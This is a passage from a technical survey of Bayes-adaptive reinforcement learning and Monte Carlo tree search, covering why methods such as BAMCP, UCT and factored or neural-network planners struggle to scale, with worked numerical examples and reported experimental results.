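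Ribeiro and colleagues tested RecBayes on foraging and predator-prey tasks in grids with up to 970,200 states and 2¹²⁵ possible observations. Its network eventually identified the right team and task in all settings. On the larger predator-prey grid, with both team and task unknown, one version of the agent needed an average of 26.3 steps, while a similar agent that knew both needed 25.0 and random play needed 353.

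The agent did worse when it knew the team but not the task, which specifies the side from which each agent should approach a target. On the same grid, it needed 78.7 steps, compared with 17.5 for the agent that knew the task and 12.1 for an original team member. On Ribeiro and colleagues' scale, where random play scores 0 and an original team member scores 1, 78.7 steps still scores 0.85 because random play takes 458. The network identified tasks more easily than teams, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the task hurts performance more while it lasts.

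The way RecBayes mixes its policies may contribute to the problem. It draws an action from the mixture at every step, which amounts to posterior sampling with a new draw each time. This kind of sampling made the agent in the chain example wander back and forth, and an agent unsure whether to approach from the north or the south could waste steps in the same way. RecBayes also cannot choose an action that all of its trained policies avoid, even if that action would reveal which task it faces. In the 2023 foraging task, BAPOSGMCP used search to improve on its four hand-written policies, none of which was a best response to any other.

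## Why do these methods struggle to scale?

Ma and Lee argue that exact Bayes-optimal planning is usually intractable because an agent cannot enumerate all the combinations of state and belief, and because it must recalculate its belief every time it reaches a new state. Root sampling avoids the recalculation during planning, but it does not reduce the number of combinations.

### Too many states of knowledge

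Suppose an action can lead to ten different states and the agent has tried it 20 times. With a Dirichlet prior, the agent's knowledge of the action is a table of ten counts that add up to 20. There are C(29, 9) = 10,015,005 such tables. Two such actions, tried 20 times each, have about 10¹⁴ possible combinations of tables, and three have about 10²¹. Exact dynamic programming needs a value for every combination the agent could reach, in each state of the environment.

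Counts discard the order of outcomes, and 20 outcomes of ten kinds can form 10²⁰ different sequences. BAMCP's tree keeps these sequences separate, but Guez and colleagues gained little by merging those with the same counts. A tree search needs only the tables that can follow from the current one, so its difficulty is the size of the tree rather than the total number of tables.

### A tree that outgrows the simulations

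With four actions and four possible next states, each step multiplies the number of paths by 16, so there are 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹², paths after ten steps. In 2012, Guez and colleagues ran experiments with 10 to 10,000 simulations per action, and even 10,000 cover at most one in 110 million of these paths. If the search spread those 10,000 simulations evenly, it would visit each three-step path two or three times and miss about 85% of the four-step paths.

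UCT concentrates its simulations on promising actions, but it cannot choose which outcomes follow them. Even if it tried only the best action at every node, four possible outcomes per step would produce 4¹⁰ paths over ten steps, about a million. A deep search is still feasible if most outcomes are unlikely enough to neglect. For example, if one next state has a probability of 0.97 at every step, a single ten-step path has a probability of 74%. But at the start of learning, the agent's predictions are usually spread over many outcomes, even if the environment is deterministic, so this is when the tree is widest.

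Root sampling does not change this, because it gives every path the same probability as before. Together with lazy sampling, it makes each simulation faster, but even 100 times as many simulations would deepen an evenly spread tree by less than two steps, since two steps multiply the number of paths by 256.

This limits the search most when information becomes useful only many steps after the agent gathers it, because BAMCP's rollouts do not adapt and the tree itself has to reach the point where the agent uses what it has learned.

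### When the agent has to pay to see its rewards

In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) studied a problem in which the agent receives a reward for every action but sees the reward only if it pays a fee up front. Their example is a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap, but having a doctor assess the result costs £5,000 per patient.

Posterior sampling and optimistic methods fail completely when an agent must accept a penalty to observe rewards. Both plan as if a particular model were true, and an agent that knows the model has no reason to accept a penalty for an observation. They therefore never learn anything about the rewards. BAMCP can represent the benefit of observing, and it makes the right choice in the limit of infinitely many simulations.

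Schulze and Evans tested it on two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The fee was 0.5, and the agent started with a Beta(½, ½) prior for each arm. If the agent pays the fee once and sees a reward of 1, its prediction for that arm rises to 0.75, and it should stay. If it sees a reward of 0, the prediction falls to 0.25, and it should switch to the other arm, which it still rates at 0.5. Later pulls then yield 0.625 on average instead of 0.5, so the agent recovers the fee in four pulls and gains from every pull after that.

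Even so, with 200,000 simulations BAMCP almost never paid for an observation when it had 30 pulls, and seldom did with 50. A Bayes-optimal agent would certainly pay in the first few pulls. BAMCP's return was closer to that of random play than to that of an agent that always pulled the better arm and paid for three observations.

Schulze and Evans attribute the failure to the rollouts. BAMCP trains its rollout policy on rewards observed in the real environment, and it observes none unless it pays to see them. The rollouts also don't adapt within a simulation, so even if one arm gives a reward on all ten simulated pulls, a rollout is still just as likely to choose the other arm. Paying therefore looks at first like a loss of 0.5 with no benefit. UCT turns to other actions, so the part of the tree where the benefit would appear grows very slowly.

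BAMCP++, an improved version of BAMCP, lets the rollout policy learn during each simulation. It also runs several rollouts from a new node before choosing between actions there. With more than 15 pulls, its return came close to that of the agent that paid for three observations. With exactly 15, even after 100,000 simulations, it still wrongly ranked not paying above paying on the first pull, because most simulated futures that begin with a payment fail to use the information gained.

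BAMCP++ also fell behind as tasks grew. On a small task with 30 episodes, it earned 28.2 out of 30, while a simple rule that pays for the first few observations of every action earned 26.1. On a task with ten states and 250 steps, it earned 32.9 out of 50, while the simple rule earned 42.9. BAMCP++ ran 200,000 simulations per step in both tasks, although the second has a far larger search tree.

The weakness also appears when the agent can observe rewards without a penalty. BAMCP had done well on the nine-state Double-loop, where each loop has four states besides the shared start. Schulze and Evans lengthened the loops to as many as ten such states and kept the budget at 10,000 simulations. BAMCP's score dropped quickly as the loops grew, until it was no better than that of a Q-learner that builds no model. If the agent believes the other loop is probably worse, the benefit of trying it is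 that the agent could repeat it many times if it turned out to be good. The search counts this benefit only if its simulations keep going around the loop after finding that it is good.

### Beliefs that the agent cannot compute or store

Even with root sampling, the search has to draw its models from the correct posterior. This is easy with Dirichlet counts. For richer models, *VariBASed* (2026) describes tracking the belief as usually intractable, and as requiring a reasonable prior and a known form for the probabilities of rewards and transitions. If one Metropolis–Hastings sample takes a millisecond, a search with 10,000 simulations needs 10 seconds of sampling before each action. If the samples come from only an approximate posterior, more simulations do not correct the error, because the search converges to the best plan for that approximation.

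When the state is hidden, the agent usually stores its belief as particles, and it can run out of useful ones. If 1,000 particles each carry a fixed policy for another agent, and every real observation rules out half of them, about one of the original particles is left after ten observations. The planner can copy the survivors to get back to 1,000, but the copies all carry the same policy. In Katt and colleagues' method, the particles regain some variety because their counts keep changing.

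Planners that take their new belief from the search tree face a similar loss. In a search of 10,000 simulations, 6,000 might try the action that the agent then takes. If the real observation had a predicted probability of 0.1%, only about six particles reach the matching node. Root sampling does not help, because the particles disappear between searches. It also makes the search depend more heavily on them, since a model missing from the particles is missing from every simulation. BAMCP avoids this problem where the state is visible and it can sample models directly from the posterior.

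Each additional agent multiplies the number of histories the particles have to cover. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, which researchers call the curse of history (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*). If one driver has a million possible histories after six steps, as in the earlier example, three such drivers have 10¹⁸ joint histories. Sampling at the root keeps these joint histories out of the tree, because each simulation carries one history per driver and the tree branches only on the planner's own actions and observations. But if a particle has a 1% chance of matching one driver's true history, and the drivers' histories are independent, it has a one-in-a-million chance of matching all three.

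### How long UCT can be misled

Even with an exact belief, the search may spend a very long time exploring the wrong branches. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) shows this with a tree in which the agent can stop or continue at each of D steps. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of (D − 1)/D, stopping at the second gives (D − 2)/D, and so on, but continuing to the end gives 1. With D = 25, the agent gets 0.96 for stopping at the first step and 0.92 for stopping at the second.

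Until the search finds the end, everything it has seen suggests stopping immediately. It continues only when the exploration bonus makes up for a difference of at least 1/D. With the bonus √(2 ln N/n), where N is the number of visits to a node and n is the number of times the search has continued from there, this requires

N ≥ exp(n / 2D²)

For D = 25, continuing 12,500 times takes at least 22,000 visits to the node, and continuing 125,000 times takes about 10⁴³ visits. Those visits must come from the node above, where the same inequality applies, so the number of simulations becomes an exponential of an exponential, repeated over many levels.

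*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected an oversight in the original proof and extended the result to other bonuses. With the bonus N^(1/4)/n^(1/2), which shrinks more slowly, a search of depth 25 still needs at least 2¹⁰²⁴ simulations to find the best path. Trying every path would take 2²⁵, about 34 million. PUCT, as used in AlphaZero, needs at least 2²⁰⁴⁸ simulations at depth 20 if its guide gives both actions the same weight.

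The bonus in the first of these results has the same form as the one Shah and colleagues used to repair the convergence proof for tree search. Later research has extended their rate to other searches. For example, *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) proved that the error at the root shrinks like 1/√n in a search that plans for the worst case among a range of models. Such a rate is compatible with the bad example because it leaves out a constant, which can be huge. Before the search reaches the end of the chain, its estimate is at most 0.96, an error of at least 0.04. For a bound of the form C/√n to still hold after 2¹⁰²⁴ simulations, C must be at least 5 × 10¹⁵². The convergence proofs also adjust the bonus at each level of the tree, so these numbers do not apply to them exactly.

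Coquelin and Munos explain that UCT's bounds are not true upper bounds, since a node's average can stay far below its real value while choices further down are still improving. They propose a safe version of UCT with much larger bonuses near the root. In a tree of depth 10, their formula multiplies the bonus for the first action by about 4,755. The search would have to try that action more than 22 million times before its bonus fell below 1, the largest possible reward, although the tree has only 1,024 leaves. Even if one half of the tree always gave a reward of 1 and the other half 0, the safe version would search both halves almost equally for a long time.

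Root sampling reproduces the behavior of UCT on the BAMDP, including this weakness. An agent that must give up reward to run several tests before the results are useful faces a similar tree, where every step toward the goal looks like a loss. The chain is a worst case, however. In Dearden's maze, where rewards are also many steps away, BAMCP did well with the help of its learned rollouts.

### Planners with guaranteed accuracy

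Some planners come with a limit on how much simulation they need. One is TrailBlazer, described in *Blazing the trails before beating the path* (Grill, Valko and Munos, 2026; first published in 2016). It estimates the value of the current state to within a chosen error ε with high probability, and the limit is on the number of simulator calls it makes to do this.

At nodes where the agent chooses an action, TrailBlazer keeps an upper and a lower bound on each action's value and drops an action when its upper bound falls below another action's lower bound. At nodes where the next state is random, it averages over sampled next states, using only as many samples as the node above needs. Each node's estimate also has separate limits on systematic error and random noise, set by the node above. Averaging many independent estimates reduces noise but not systematic error, so the planner can often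 use noisy estimates from deep in the tree, which take less computation.

If each action has at most N possible next states, the number of simulator calls is of the order of

(1/ε)^max(2, log(Nκ)/log(1/γ))

apart from smaller factors. The number κ measures how many actions per step stay close to optimal. It lies between 1 and the total number of actions. With four actions, four next states, γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 10,000 calls in the worst case and 100 in the best. With γ = 0.95, it comes to 10⁵⁴ in the worst case and 10²⁷ in the best. A guarantee for a patient agent can thus be sound and still far out of reach.

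Fewer calls are enough when the best action is clearly better than the others everywhere along good plans. In that case about 1/ε² calls are enough, even with infinitely many next states, which is the same order as for estimating the mean of a single random quantity.

TrailBlazer must be able to draw any number of samples from any node in the search tree. In a BAMDP, this would require updating beliefs inside the tree, which root sampling avoids, so TrailBlazer suits only priors that are easy to update.

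### What the hardness of POMDPs implies

A better search algorithm cannot remove the difficulty in every case. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, and PSPACE-complete if it is also in PSPACE itself. Most researchers believe that PSPACE-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution.

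Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, summarize how hard it is to plan in a known POMDP. With a fixed number of steps, deciding whether some policy reaches a given reward is PSPACE-complete. With infinitely many steps and discounted rewards, the question is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Dobson and colleagues add that approximate planning is also hard. By contrast, dynamic programming solves an ordinary MDP with at most K states, K actions and K steps in about K⁴ operations.

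An agent that must learn a POMDP faces at least this difficulty, because its prior might allow only one model, which leaves a known POMDP to solve. The case of visible states needs a separate argument, because a BAMDP is a special kind of POMDP, one whose hidden part, the model, never changes, and a special case can be easier than the general one.

In a latent MDP, chance picks one MDP from a finite list and the agent is not told which. If the agent knows the list and the probabilities, this is a BAMDP with a finite prior. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) reports that exact planning for it is PSPACE-hard. Bovy and colleagues report that planning for the worst model on the list, instead of the average, is PSPACE-complete. If the agent must learn the list from experience, the number of samples can grow as (SA)ᴹ, where S, A and M are the numbers of states, actions and models. With ten states, four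 actions and five models, (SA)ᴹ is about 100 million.

These results rule out a method that is always both exact and fast, unless P = PSPACE, which most researchers doubt. They do not show that typical problems are hard, so theorists look for conditions that make planning easier. Dobson and colleagues found one, which they call decodability. A POMDP is decodable with constant ρ if, whatever the hidden state, guessing it from the latest observation alone succeeds with probability at least ρ. For any fixed ρ, their algorithm's running time is quasipolynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

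For an agent with an unknown model, this helps only if the list of models is short. The visible state alone does not reveal the model. If L models all allow the same states, no method of guessing the model from the state can be right more than 1/L of the time under every model, so ρ = 1/L. The exponent in the running time contains 1/ρ, so it grows in proportion to the number of models.

### The information horizon

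Arumugam and Singh asked which BAMDPs are easier than others. Once the agent knows the true model, it only has to follow that model's optimal policy, and it can compute the optimal policy for each possible model in advance. They therefore define the information horizon as the first step by which the agent is guaranteed to know the true model, whatever policy it follows and whatever outcomes occur.

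Let X be the number of hyperstates, Θ the number of possible models, H the total number of steps and I the information horizon. Ordinary dynamic programming on the BAMDP takes of the order of X × A × S × Θ × H operations. If the planner solves each model separately and uses those solutions from step I onward, the cost becomes

Θ × S × A × (X × I + S × (H − I))

With a million hyperstates, ten states, four actions, five models and 1,000 steps, the ordinary method takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations. If the information horizon is 10, the new method takes about 2 × 10⁹, because it replaces the factor of 1,000 steps with 10. The count is still proportional to the number of hyperstates, X, and Arumugam and Singh regard even the new method as intractable.

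The definition is also very strict because it covers all policies. In the chain with a reward at one unknown end, an agent that starts 10 steps from each end can learn which end has the reward in 10 moves by walking straight to one of them. The information horizon is still infinite, because an agent that paces back and forth in the middle never learns this. Arumugam and Singh suggest limiting the set of policies in such cases, but even that does not help when no observation completely excludes a model. In the example with two types of driver, no number of yields completely rules out the pushy type.

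The analysis assumes that the agent has a finite list of models that includes the true one. This excludes the usual Dirichlet prior, under which the unknown probabilities can take any value. After 1,000 pulls of an arm that gives a reward half the time, the agent's estimate still has a standard deviation of about 0.016, and this uncertainty keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

Arumugam and Singh propose rounding beliefs to a finite grid that includes certainty in each model, to reduce the number of hyperstates and the information horizon. With grid points at 0, 0.5 and 1, the first yield raises the probability that the driver is considerate from 0.5 to 0.9, which the planner rounds to 1. The planner then becomes certain of the driver's type after a single meeting, but it may be wrong.

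Arumugam and Singh bound the reward that such rounding can lose. If rounding moves no belief by more than δ, the total loss over H steps is at most 4δ(H − 1)H². For the three-point grid, δ is 0.25, so the bound over 20 steps is 7,600, although no policy can earn more than 20. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the planner would need about 15,000 grid points for two models and more than 10¹⁶ for five. A fine grid also makes the horizon infinite again in the driving example, because alternating yields and refusals can keep the belief near 0.5 indefinitely.

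They remark that BAMCP's use of posterior samples and its rollout policy implicitly assume a short information horizon, typically a single step. This is accurate for the rollouts, which continue as if there were nothing left to learn, but less accurate inside the tree, where the search can choose different actions after different outcomes.

*Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) requires only that the agent can identify the model with high probability. Its planner computes a full plan for the first W steps, then picks the most likely model and follows that model's optimal policy. The running time is (SA)ᵂ times a polynomial factor. If any two models differ by at least δ in their predictions for every state and action, a W of about 2 ln(L/ε)/δ² is enough, where L is the number of models and ε is the tolerated loss.

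If two models give an outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, δ is 0.8, and W is about 10 when ε is 0.1. With ten states and four actions, (10 × 4)^W is then 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶. If δ is only 0.1, W rises to about 600. Chen and colleagues also proved that an exponent of roughly this form is hard to avoid in any algorithm that works for all such problems. Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve.

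## Can structure and neural networks make the search affordable?

The hardness results describe worst cases, and many practical problems have regularities that a planner can use. A computer in a network usually affects only a few others, and similar beliefs usually call for similar actions. Several methods still plan by simulating futures from the current belief, but represent the model, the belief or the values more compactly.

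### Fewer quantities to learn

In the network of ten computers, BA-POMCP needs about 22 million counts because it treats every combination of working and failing computers as a separate state. If, for a given action, a computer's next condition depends only on its present condition and those of two neighbors, its table for that action needs one row for each of the 2³ = 8 combinations, with two counts per row. Ten computers and 21 actions then require 3,360 counts. If each ping result depends on a single computer, the observations add 2 × 3 × 21 = 126 counts, for a total of 3,486.

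The agent also needs less data. A row that specifies three computers applies to all 128 possible conditions of the other seven, so one observation improves the predictions for 128 states.

The agent can set up such tables only if it knows which variables affect which. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs*, by Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, lets the agent learn this. In their factored BA-POMDP, each particle contains a state, a graph for each action showing what every variable depends on, and counts for the tables that the graphs require. Each simulation of the tree search draws a particle and keeps its graphs until the simulation ends.

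Ross and Pineau's *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* had already proposed learning such graphs in 2008, for environments with visible states. Its planner samples N next states for each action and updates its belief about the graphs after each sample. With four actions, N = 5 and a search four steps deep, this takes about 168,000 updates. Keeping the graphs fixed during a simulation avoids these updates.

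Bayes' rule favors graphs that explain the data without unnecessary links. Suppose the agent has listened 20 times in the Tiger problem, ten times with the tiger on each side, and heard correctly eight times out of ten on both sides. With Beta(1,1) priors, a graph that links the sound to the tiger's position gives this data a probability of 1/245,025. Without the link, the probability is 1/3,879,876, about 16 times lower. Adding a second link, from a lamp that has nothing to do with the tiger, splits the data into four groups of five. If each group has four correct sounds, the probability is 1/810,000, about 3.3 times lower than with the first link alone.

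In the real problem, the agent doesn't see where the tiger was, so it has to weigh graphs and past states together. Resampling never changes the graphs inside the particles, and repeating it eventually leaves copies of a single graph, which may be wrong. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato therefore replace the particles whenever they fit the observations too poorly. Their method draws a sequence of states that could have produced the agent's whole history. It then proposes a change to a graph, accepts or rejects it by Metropolis–Hastings, using probability ratios like the ones above, and recounts the transitions. Each replacement has to go back over the entire history, and drawing the states can require a calculation for every possible pair of current and next states, which is 65,536 pairs per step for 256 states.

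They tested the method on a version of the Tiger problem with seven irrelevant yes-or-no features, which raise the number of states from two to 256. A complete table for the sounds needs 512 counts, although four are enough. The agent initially believed that it heard correctly 60% of the time, but the true figure was 85%. BA-POMCP did not improve in 400 episodes, but the factored method did. A factored agent that never replaced its particles got worse with experience. In some runs it settled on a graph in which the sound did not depend on the tiger and then opened doors at random, for an average return of −45.

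In a second task, the agent had to cross a grid with hidden traps, where moves succeeded 15% of the time instead of 95%. The factored agents learned the grid in fewer than 200 episodes, while BA-POMCP had not learned it after 500. In a third task, an aircraft had to avoid a moving obstacle. No method finished learning this task in 500 episodes, but the new method outperformed even an agent that knew the correct graph but did not replace its particles. Part of the new method's advantage therefore comes from a better belief update, which BA-POMCP lacked in all the tests.

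Factoring reduces the memory and data the agent needs, but it does not shrink the search tree. In the network with 21 actions and three observations, each step still multiplies the number of possible histories by 63.

### Models that need no states or no tables

A factored model still needs a designer to name the variables. Joel Veness and colleagues removed this requirement in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that plans with a weighted mixture of all computable environments. No computer can run it, so Veness and colleagues replaced the mixture with a smaller one, whose members predict the next bit of the agent's observations and rewards from at most the last D bits of its history.

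Each member is a small decision tree. It either predicts immediately or reads one more past bit and continues with a separate subtree for each value. The number of such trees with depth at most D is N(D) = N(D − 1)² + 1, with N(0) = 1. There are 458,330 trees for D = 5 and about 10¹⁸¹ for D = 10.

Context tree weighting, a technique from data compression, averages all of these models exactly. It stores one large tree, and each node counts the bits that followed its context. Each node gives half its weight to its own counts and half to the combined predictions of its two children. A new bit changes only the D + 1 nodes along one path, so for D = 10 the agent updates its belief over 10¹⁸¹ models in 11 steps. This is fast enough to update the belief inside the search tree. The search reverses the changes when each simulation ends.

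In exchange for this generality, the agent has a short memory and learns slowly. If each step produces ten bits, D = 50 covers only the last five steps. The model also does not represent positions or objects, so it has to learn separately about contexts that a person would recognize as similar. Veness and colleagues' agent learned Tiger, tic-tac-toe and a simplified form of poker without knowing the rules. On a partially observable version of PacMan, it kept improving but did not reach the best possible play.

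A neural network can treat similar states similarly without a graph. BADDr, the 2022 method by Katt and colleagues, replaces BA-POMCP's count tables with neural networks. For the ten computers, a network with 31 inputs (ten conditions and 21 possible actions), 64 hidden units and ten outputs has about 2,700 weights. After each real step, BADDr trains a particle's network on the transition that took place according to that particle.

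BADDr uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. Each pattern of missing units gives a slightly different network, and BADDr treats these networks as samples from an approximate posterior. If their predictions of what happens next differ widely, the agent is uncertain.

Katt and colleagues proved that replacing the tables loses nothing if the stored parameters always give the same predictions as the full history would. Dirichlet counts meet this condition, but networks generally don't, because training on the same transitions in a different order produces different weights. With networks, the search therefore plans using an approximate belief. In their experiments, BADDr was competitive with earlier methods on small problems and solved much larger ones that they could not handle.

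### Sharing values between similar beliefs

BAMCP gives every simulated history its own node, and a visit to one node doesn't update the estimates for any other. In *Bayes-Adaptive Simulation-based Search with Value Function Approximation*, Guez, Heess and colleagues (2014) replaced the tree with a function that estimates the value of any history, so each simulation also changes the estimates for histories it did not visit.

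Their method, BAFA, starts each search by drawing M models from the posterior. During a simulation, it keeps a weight zₘ for each of these models and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every simulated transition. The value of action a in state s after history h is

Q(h, s, a) = Σₘ Σₖ zₘ(h) Wₘₖ φₖ(s, a)

where the φₖ are numbers that describe the state and action, such as a position or a speed. The search learns the table W. After each simulation, it adjusts W so that the formula comes closer to the returns that followed.

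Suppose M = 2, and the models start with equal weights and give an arm payout chances of 0.3 and 0.7. A payout and a failure, in either order, have a probability of 0.21 under both models, so the weights stay at 0.5 each and the two histories share one value. Two payouts change the weights to about 0.16 and 0.84, and three change them to about 0.07 and 0.93. These weights are close, so a simulation with three payouts also improves the value estimate for two.

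BAFA still uses root sampling, and the M models serve only to describe histories. Guez and colleagues also gave a shorter proof that root sampling is valid, and this proof covers continuous states. BAMCP cannot plan far in a continuous space because two simulated next states are practically never identical. Every simulation would create a new node just below the root, and the tree would never grow deeper. BAFA avoids this problem by estimating values with a formula, which does not need states to repeat exactly.

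However, the formula can only represent values that change linearly with the weights. Suppose a safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and an unknown arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, each equally likely. With two pulls left, trying the unknown arm first has a value of 1.16, and taking the safe arm first has a value of 1.0. If W is exactly right whenever the model is known, the formula makes the QMDP error and gives both choices a value of 1.2. BAFA fits W to simulated returns, so it doesn't necessarily make this error, but no W gives the correct values for every belief.

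The first test was a bandit with a discount factor of 0.99 and a safe arm that gives a reward of 0.2. Guez and colleagues weighted each wrong decision by how far the unknown arm's Gittins index was from 0.2. Even with two sampled models, BAFA needed considerably fewer simulations than BAMCP to reduce its errors, and it came close to Bayes-optimal decisions. In 2012, merging nodes with identical counts had helped BAMCP only marginally, so most of BAFA's gain probably comes from sharing values between beliefs that are similar but not identical.

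BAFA also needed fewer simulations than BAMCP in two continuous control tasks. In one, it learned to swing up and balance a pendulum after a few seconds of interaction. BAMCP had to divide the continuous states into discrete cells for these comparisons. Both tasks are simple, and a designer still has to choose suitable φₖ for each new problem.

### Continuous control from a fixed set of data

Chen and colleagues kept the tree for continuous problems and limited its branching with double progressive widening, a method that rules out root sampling. A node adds a new action only when its visit count, raised to a power below 1, reaches the number of actions it already has. With a power of 0.5, a node with 100 visits has about ten actions.

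The agent of Chen and colleagues learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and cannot act in the real environment during training. Many models fit such data equally well but make different predictions about situations the data do not cover. Chen and colleagues therefore train several neural networks on the data, treat them as equally likely at first, and reweight them by Bayes' rule as the agent observes new transitions.

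All the networks can be wrong in a region with no data, and reweighting them cannot correct this, so the search subtracts a penalty from the reward where the networks disagree. If five networks estimate the return from an action as 10, 10, 10, 10 and 5, the standard deviation is 2, and a penalty with a weight of 1 lowers the reward by 2. Average performance fell without the penalty. However, the penalty also discourages the agent from entering unfamiliar situations to learn about them, which a Bayes-optimal agent would do if the information were valuable enough.

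Running a search for every action would be slow, so Chen and colleagues use the search during training to improve a policy network, which then acts alone. They tested this method on 12 tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data for simulated walking and running robots. Its average score was the highest, at 80.25, compared with 76.50 for the next best method, MOBILE. More than half of that lead comes from a single task, a hopping robot with data from random behavior, where their method scored 31.4 and MOBILE scored 8.0. On the other 11 tasks, the average lead is about 2 points, and each result averages only three training runs.

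A second experiment shows more clearly where the improvement comes from. The task was to keep the plasma in a simulated fusion reactor close to a target, with 28 state variables and 14 controls. The table shows the average return on three such tasks; values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Networks weighted equally, no search | −70.98 |
| Networks reweighted by Bayes' rule, no search | −28.03 |
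| Networks reweighted by Bayes' rule, with search | −20.61 |

Reweighting the networks improved the return by about 43, and adding the search improved it by another 7. The results varied considerably between training runs, so the search's contribution is uncertain. In these tests, a neural network trained on data from a reactor in San Diego stood in for the real reactor.

Reweighting usually also made the networks' predictions more accurate. On the D4RL tasks, it reduced the overall prediction error in 10 of 12 cases. For the hopping robot with partly expert data, the error fell from 201.5 to 37.6.

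### Rewards that come only at the end

A compact model does not help the search find a reward that requires a long sequence of correct actions. In the temporal-logic tasks of Hau and Abate, the agent may have to visit three places in a given order, with no reward until it reaches the last one. The best move from a given cell depends on which places the agent has already visited.

Temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. Hau and Abate translate each task into an automaton, a diagram whose states record the agent's progress, and add the automaton's current state q to the hyperstate. The planner has the automaton from the start, so it doesn't have to learn the automaton's transitions. It creates the combined states only when a simulation reaches them. If a simulation enters a state from which the agent can no longer complete the task, the search stops the simulation and assigns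 it a value of zero.

After the same 75 training episodes, this planner succeeded on the three-place task 99.81% of the time, compared with 7.84% for ordinary BAMCP. On a task that requires visiting two places repeatedly, it completed 4.54 rounds on average, compared with 0.08 for BAMCP. These results do not show that the planner's search is more efficient in general, because BAMCP had no record of which part of the task remained.

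The adapted planner also received a smaller reward for each new stage of the task, designed so that it did not change which policies are best. Without these intermediate rewards, the planner succeeded 5.67% of the time after 75 episodes and needed 175 episodes to finish learning, so they mattered nearly as much as the record of progress. They require someone to describe the task in stages, which is easy for a list of places but harder for a goal such as finding a better treatment.

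Hau and Abate also used the model to avoid mistakes during training. If the action chosen by the search was too likely to cause failure at the next step, the agent took the second-best action instead. Over 40 episodes, this reduced the average number of violations from 21.5 to 18.7, a difference about as large as the standard deviation of either figure. Besides the grid tasks, they tested a simulated cart that balances a pole. Its states are continuous, so they used a set of reweighted neural networks, as Chen and colleagues did.

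### Searching with estimates that may be wrong

AlphaZero uses a neural network to estimate the values of new nodes, and its successor MuZero also learns the model it searches with. Such a search uses the networks' estimates as if they were correct, even in situations absent from their training. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) tracks how uncertain these estimates are and uses the uncertainty to guide exploration.

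Their method passes a return and its variance up the tree. If the errors at different steps are independent, the variance of a simulated return is the sum of the variances at each step, with the variance t steps away multiplied by γ²ᵗ. Suppose the rewards along a path are certain, but the path ends after three steps at a state whose value has a standard deviation of 1. With γ = 0.95, the standard deviation of this path's return at the root is 0.95³ ≈ 0.86. The search adds β times the average standard deviation to each action's value, so an agent can set out toward an unfamiliar state many steps away.

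This is an uncertainty bonus, like the one in BEB. It takes less computation than planning over beliefs because the search does not simulate how new data would change the networks. Like other bonuses, it can attract the agent to uncertain outcomes that would not affect any later choice. The guiding policy also has to learn to explore, because a policy trained only to collect reward would steer the search away from unfamiliar states.

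Oren and colleagues tested the method on versions of DeepSea, the grid task with one distant reward, which ordinary AlphaZero and MuZero are practically unable to solve. The method solved these tasks much faster than a version that used the same uncertainty estimates but did not pass them through the search. It also needed far fewer attempts than AlphaZero to find correct programs in Subleq, a minimal programming language. AlphaZero does not deliberately explore, so the comparison with the other version of the method is better evidence that passing uncertainty through the search helps.

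A network's estimates can be wrong even when the agent knows exactly how its world works. *A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning* (Greshler, Ben Eli and colleagues, 2024) studies this case, using the example of two actions with estimated values of 15 ± 10 and 20 ± 2. An ordinary tree search keeps choosing the second action until its exploration bonus makes it try the first. If the errors are normally distributed with these standard deviations, the first action has a 31% chance of being better, so the search should try it far more often.

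One of their two methods uses posterior sampling inside the search. At each node, it samples a value for every action from that action's distribution and follows the action with the highest sample. When it reaches a new node, it uses the network to estimate the values there and their uncertainty. It then updates the distributions above, taking the distribution of the best action's value at each level. The calculation assumes that errors in different branches are independent, but the network may make similar errors on similar positions.

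Greshler and colleagues proved that the search loses less, on average, when the prior is more informative about where the best path lies. But their bound is loose. In a tree where only one of 1,024 leaves gives a reward, the bound is better than searching every leaf blindly only if the prior puts about 96% of its probability on a single leaf and spreads the rest evenly.

In maze tasks with accurate uncertainty estimates, both methods searched much more effectively than ordinary tree search. Greshler and colleagues could compute these estimates for the mazes, but an agent normally has to learn them. They tested two popular ways of learning the estimates, and neither was accurate enough to improve planning. This result also matters for methods that use networks to represent a posterior over environments, because they too need accurate estimates of when the networks are likely to be wrong.

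### Planning for the worst plausible model

An agent whose transition probabilities may be wrong can plan for the worst model in a chosen set instead of averaging over a posterior, so it needs no prior. In the robust tree search that Dam and colleagues published in 2025, the designer supplies a model and a limit on how far the true probabilities may differ from it. At each node, the search uses whichever transition probabilities within that limit give the lowest value. With S possible next states, finding them takes on the order of S log S operations, compared with S for an ordinary average, so robustness adds little computation.

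Dam and colleagues tested the search on Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes. The planner's model assumed a slip probability of 0.3. The table shows success rates for the ordinary search and for two robust versions, each using a different measure of the distance between models.

| True slip probability | Ordinary search | Robust, chi-squared distance | Robust, Wasserstein distance |
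|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 55% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 35% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 18% | 20% |

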